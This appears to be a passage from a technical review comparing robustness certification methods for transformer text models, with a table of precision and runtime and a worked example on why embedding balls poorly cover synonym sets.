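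The table compares the methods. Radius ratios are relative to CROWN-BaF, except those for DeepT and DROWN, which are relative to the baselines in their respective papers. The last column gives the kind of perturbation and either the largest text model in the results discussed here or the datasets.

| Method | Stored for each quantity | Precision | Time | Text model and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
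| IBP | Two numbers | Radius of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ after normal training | About two forward passes | Three blocks, ball around one or two words; one block, word substitutions after IBP training |
| CROWN-BaF | Two linear functions | ℓ2 radius of 0.07 to 0.48 | 8 to 11 seconds for six blocks | Six blocks and TinyBERT, ball around one word |
| DeepT | Coefficients of shared symbols | 28 times the radius, on average | 100 to 1,000 times faster than enumeration | Long word sequences, any synonym at every position |
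| Logarithmic softmax bounds | Curves for the softmax weights | Margin 1.2% better at a fixed radius | Depends on the solver | Three blocks, ball around one word |
| GaLileo | Linear functions | Up to 3.24 times the radius | Similar to CROWN-BaF | SST and Yelp transformers, balls around several words |
| DROWN | Two pairs of linear functions | Up to 4.68 times the radius | About twice its baseline | Transformers, certified radii |
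| r-BuFFeT | Two linear functions | Up to 1.8 times the radius at six blocks | 1.1 to 1.7 times CROWN-BaF | Six blocks and TinyBERT, ball around one word |
| o-BuFFeT | Two linear functions and adjustable α values | Up to 3.6 times the radius at six blocks | 34 to 97 times CROWN-BaF | Six blocks and TinyBERT, ball around one word |

These ratios can't be used to rank the newer methods, because some are averages, others are best cases, and the networks differ. Liu and colleagues call CROWN-BaF the state of the art and use it as their main baseline, although they cite DeepT and GaLileo, so it is unclear whether BuFFeT certifies larger radii than either of those two.

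### Embedding balls and full synonym sets

Most of these certificates cover a ball around one word's vector, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this ball may contain few meaningful words. For a one-block transformer on SST, for example, a synonym at a distance of 0.6 would lie outside CROWN-BaF's average ℓ2 ball.

A ball large enough to reach every synonym also extends in many directions where there are no synonyms. Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin is 1 + 1.5δ₁ + 2δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in two coordinates, and the only synonym changes them by 0.8 and −0.6. This synonym is at ℓ2 distance 1, and the bound there is still 1. Over the whole ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the bound falls as low as 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the largest radius it can certify is 0.4.

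DeepT's synonym experiments let every word change to any of its synonyms. The *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* project page reports a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. These sequences must have had far fewer variants than the median IMDB review's 10³¹. The paper calls this the first certification of transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. The transformer Xu and colleagues certified in 2020 read only short inputs.

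Better verifiers can be combined with better input sets. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method with boxes around meaningful words instead of balls.
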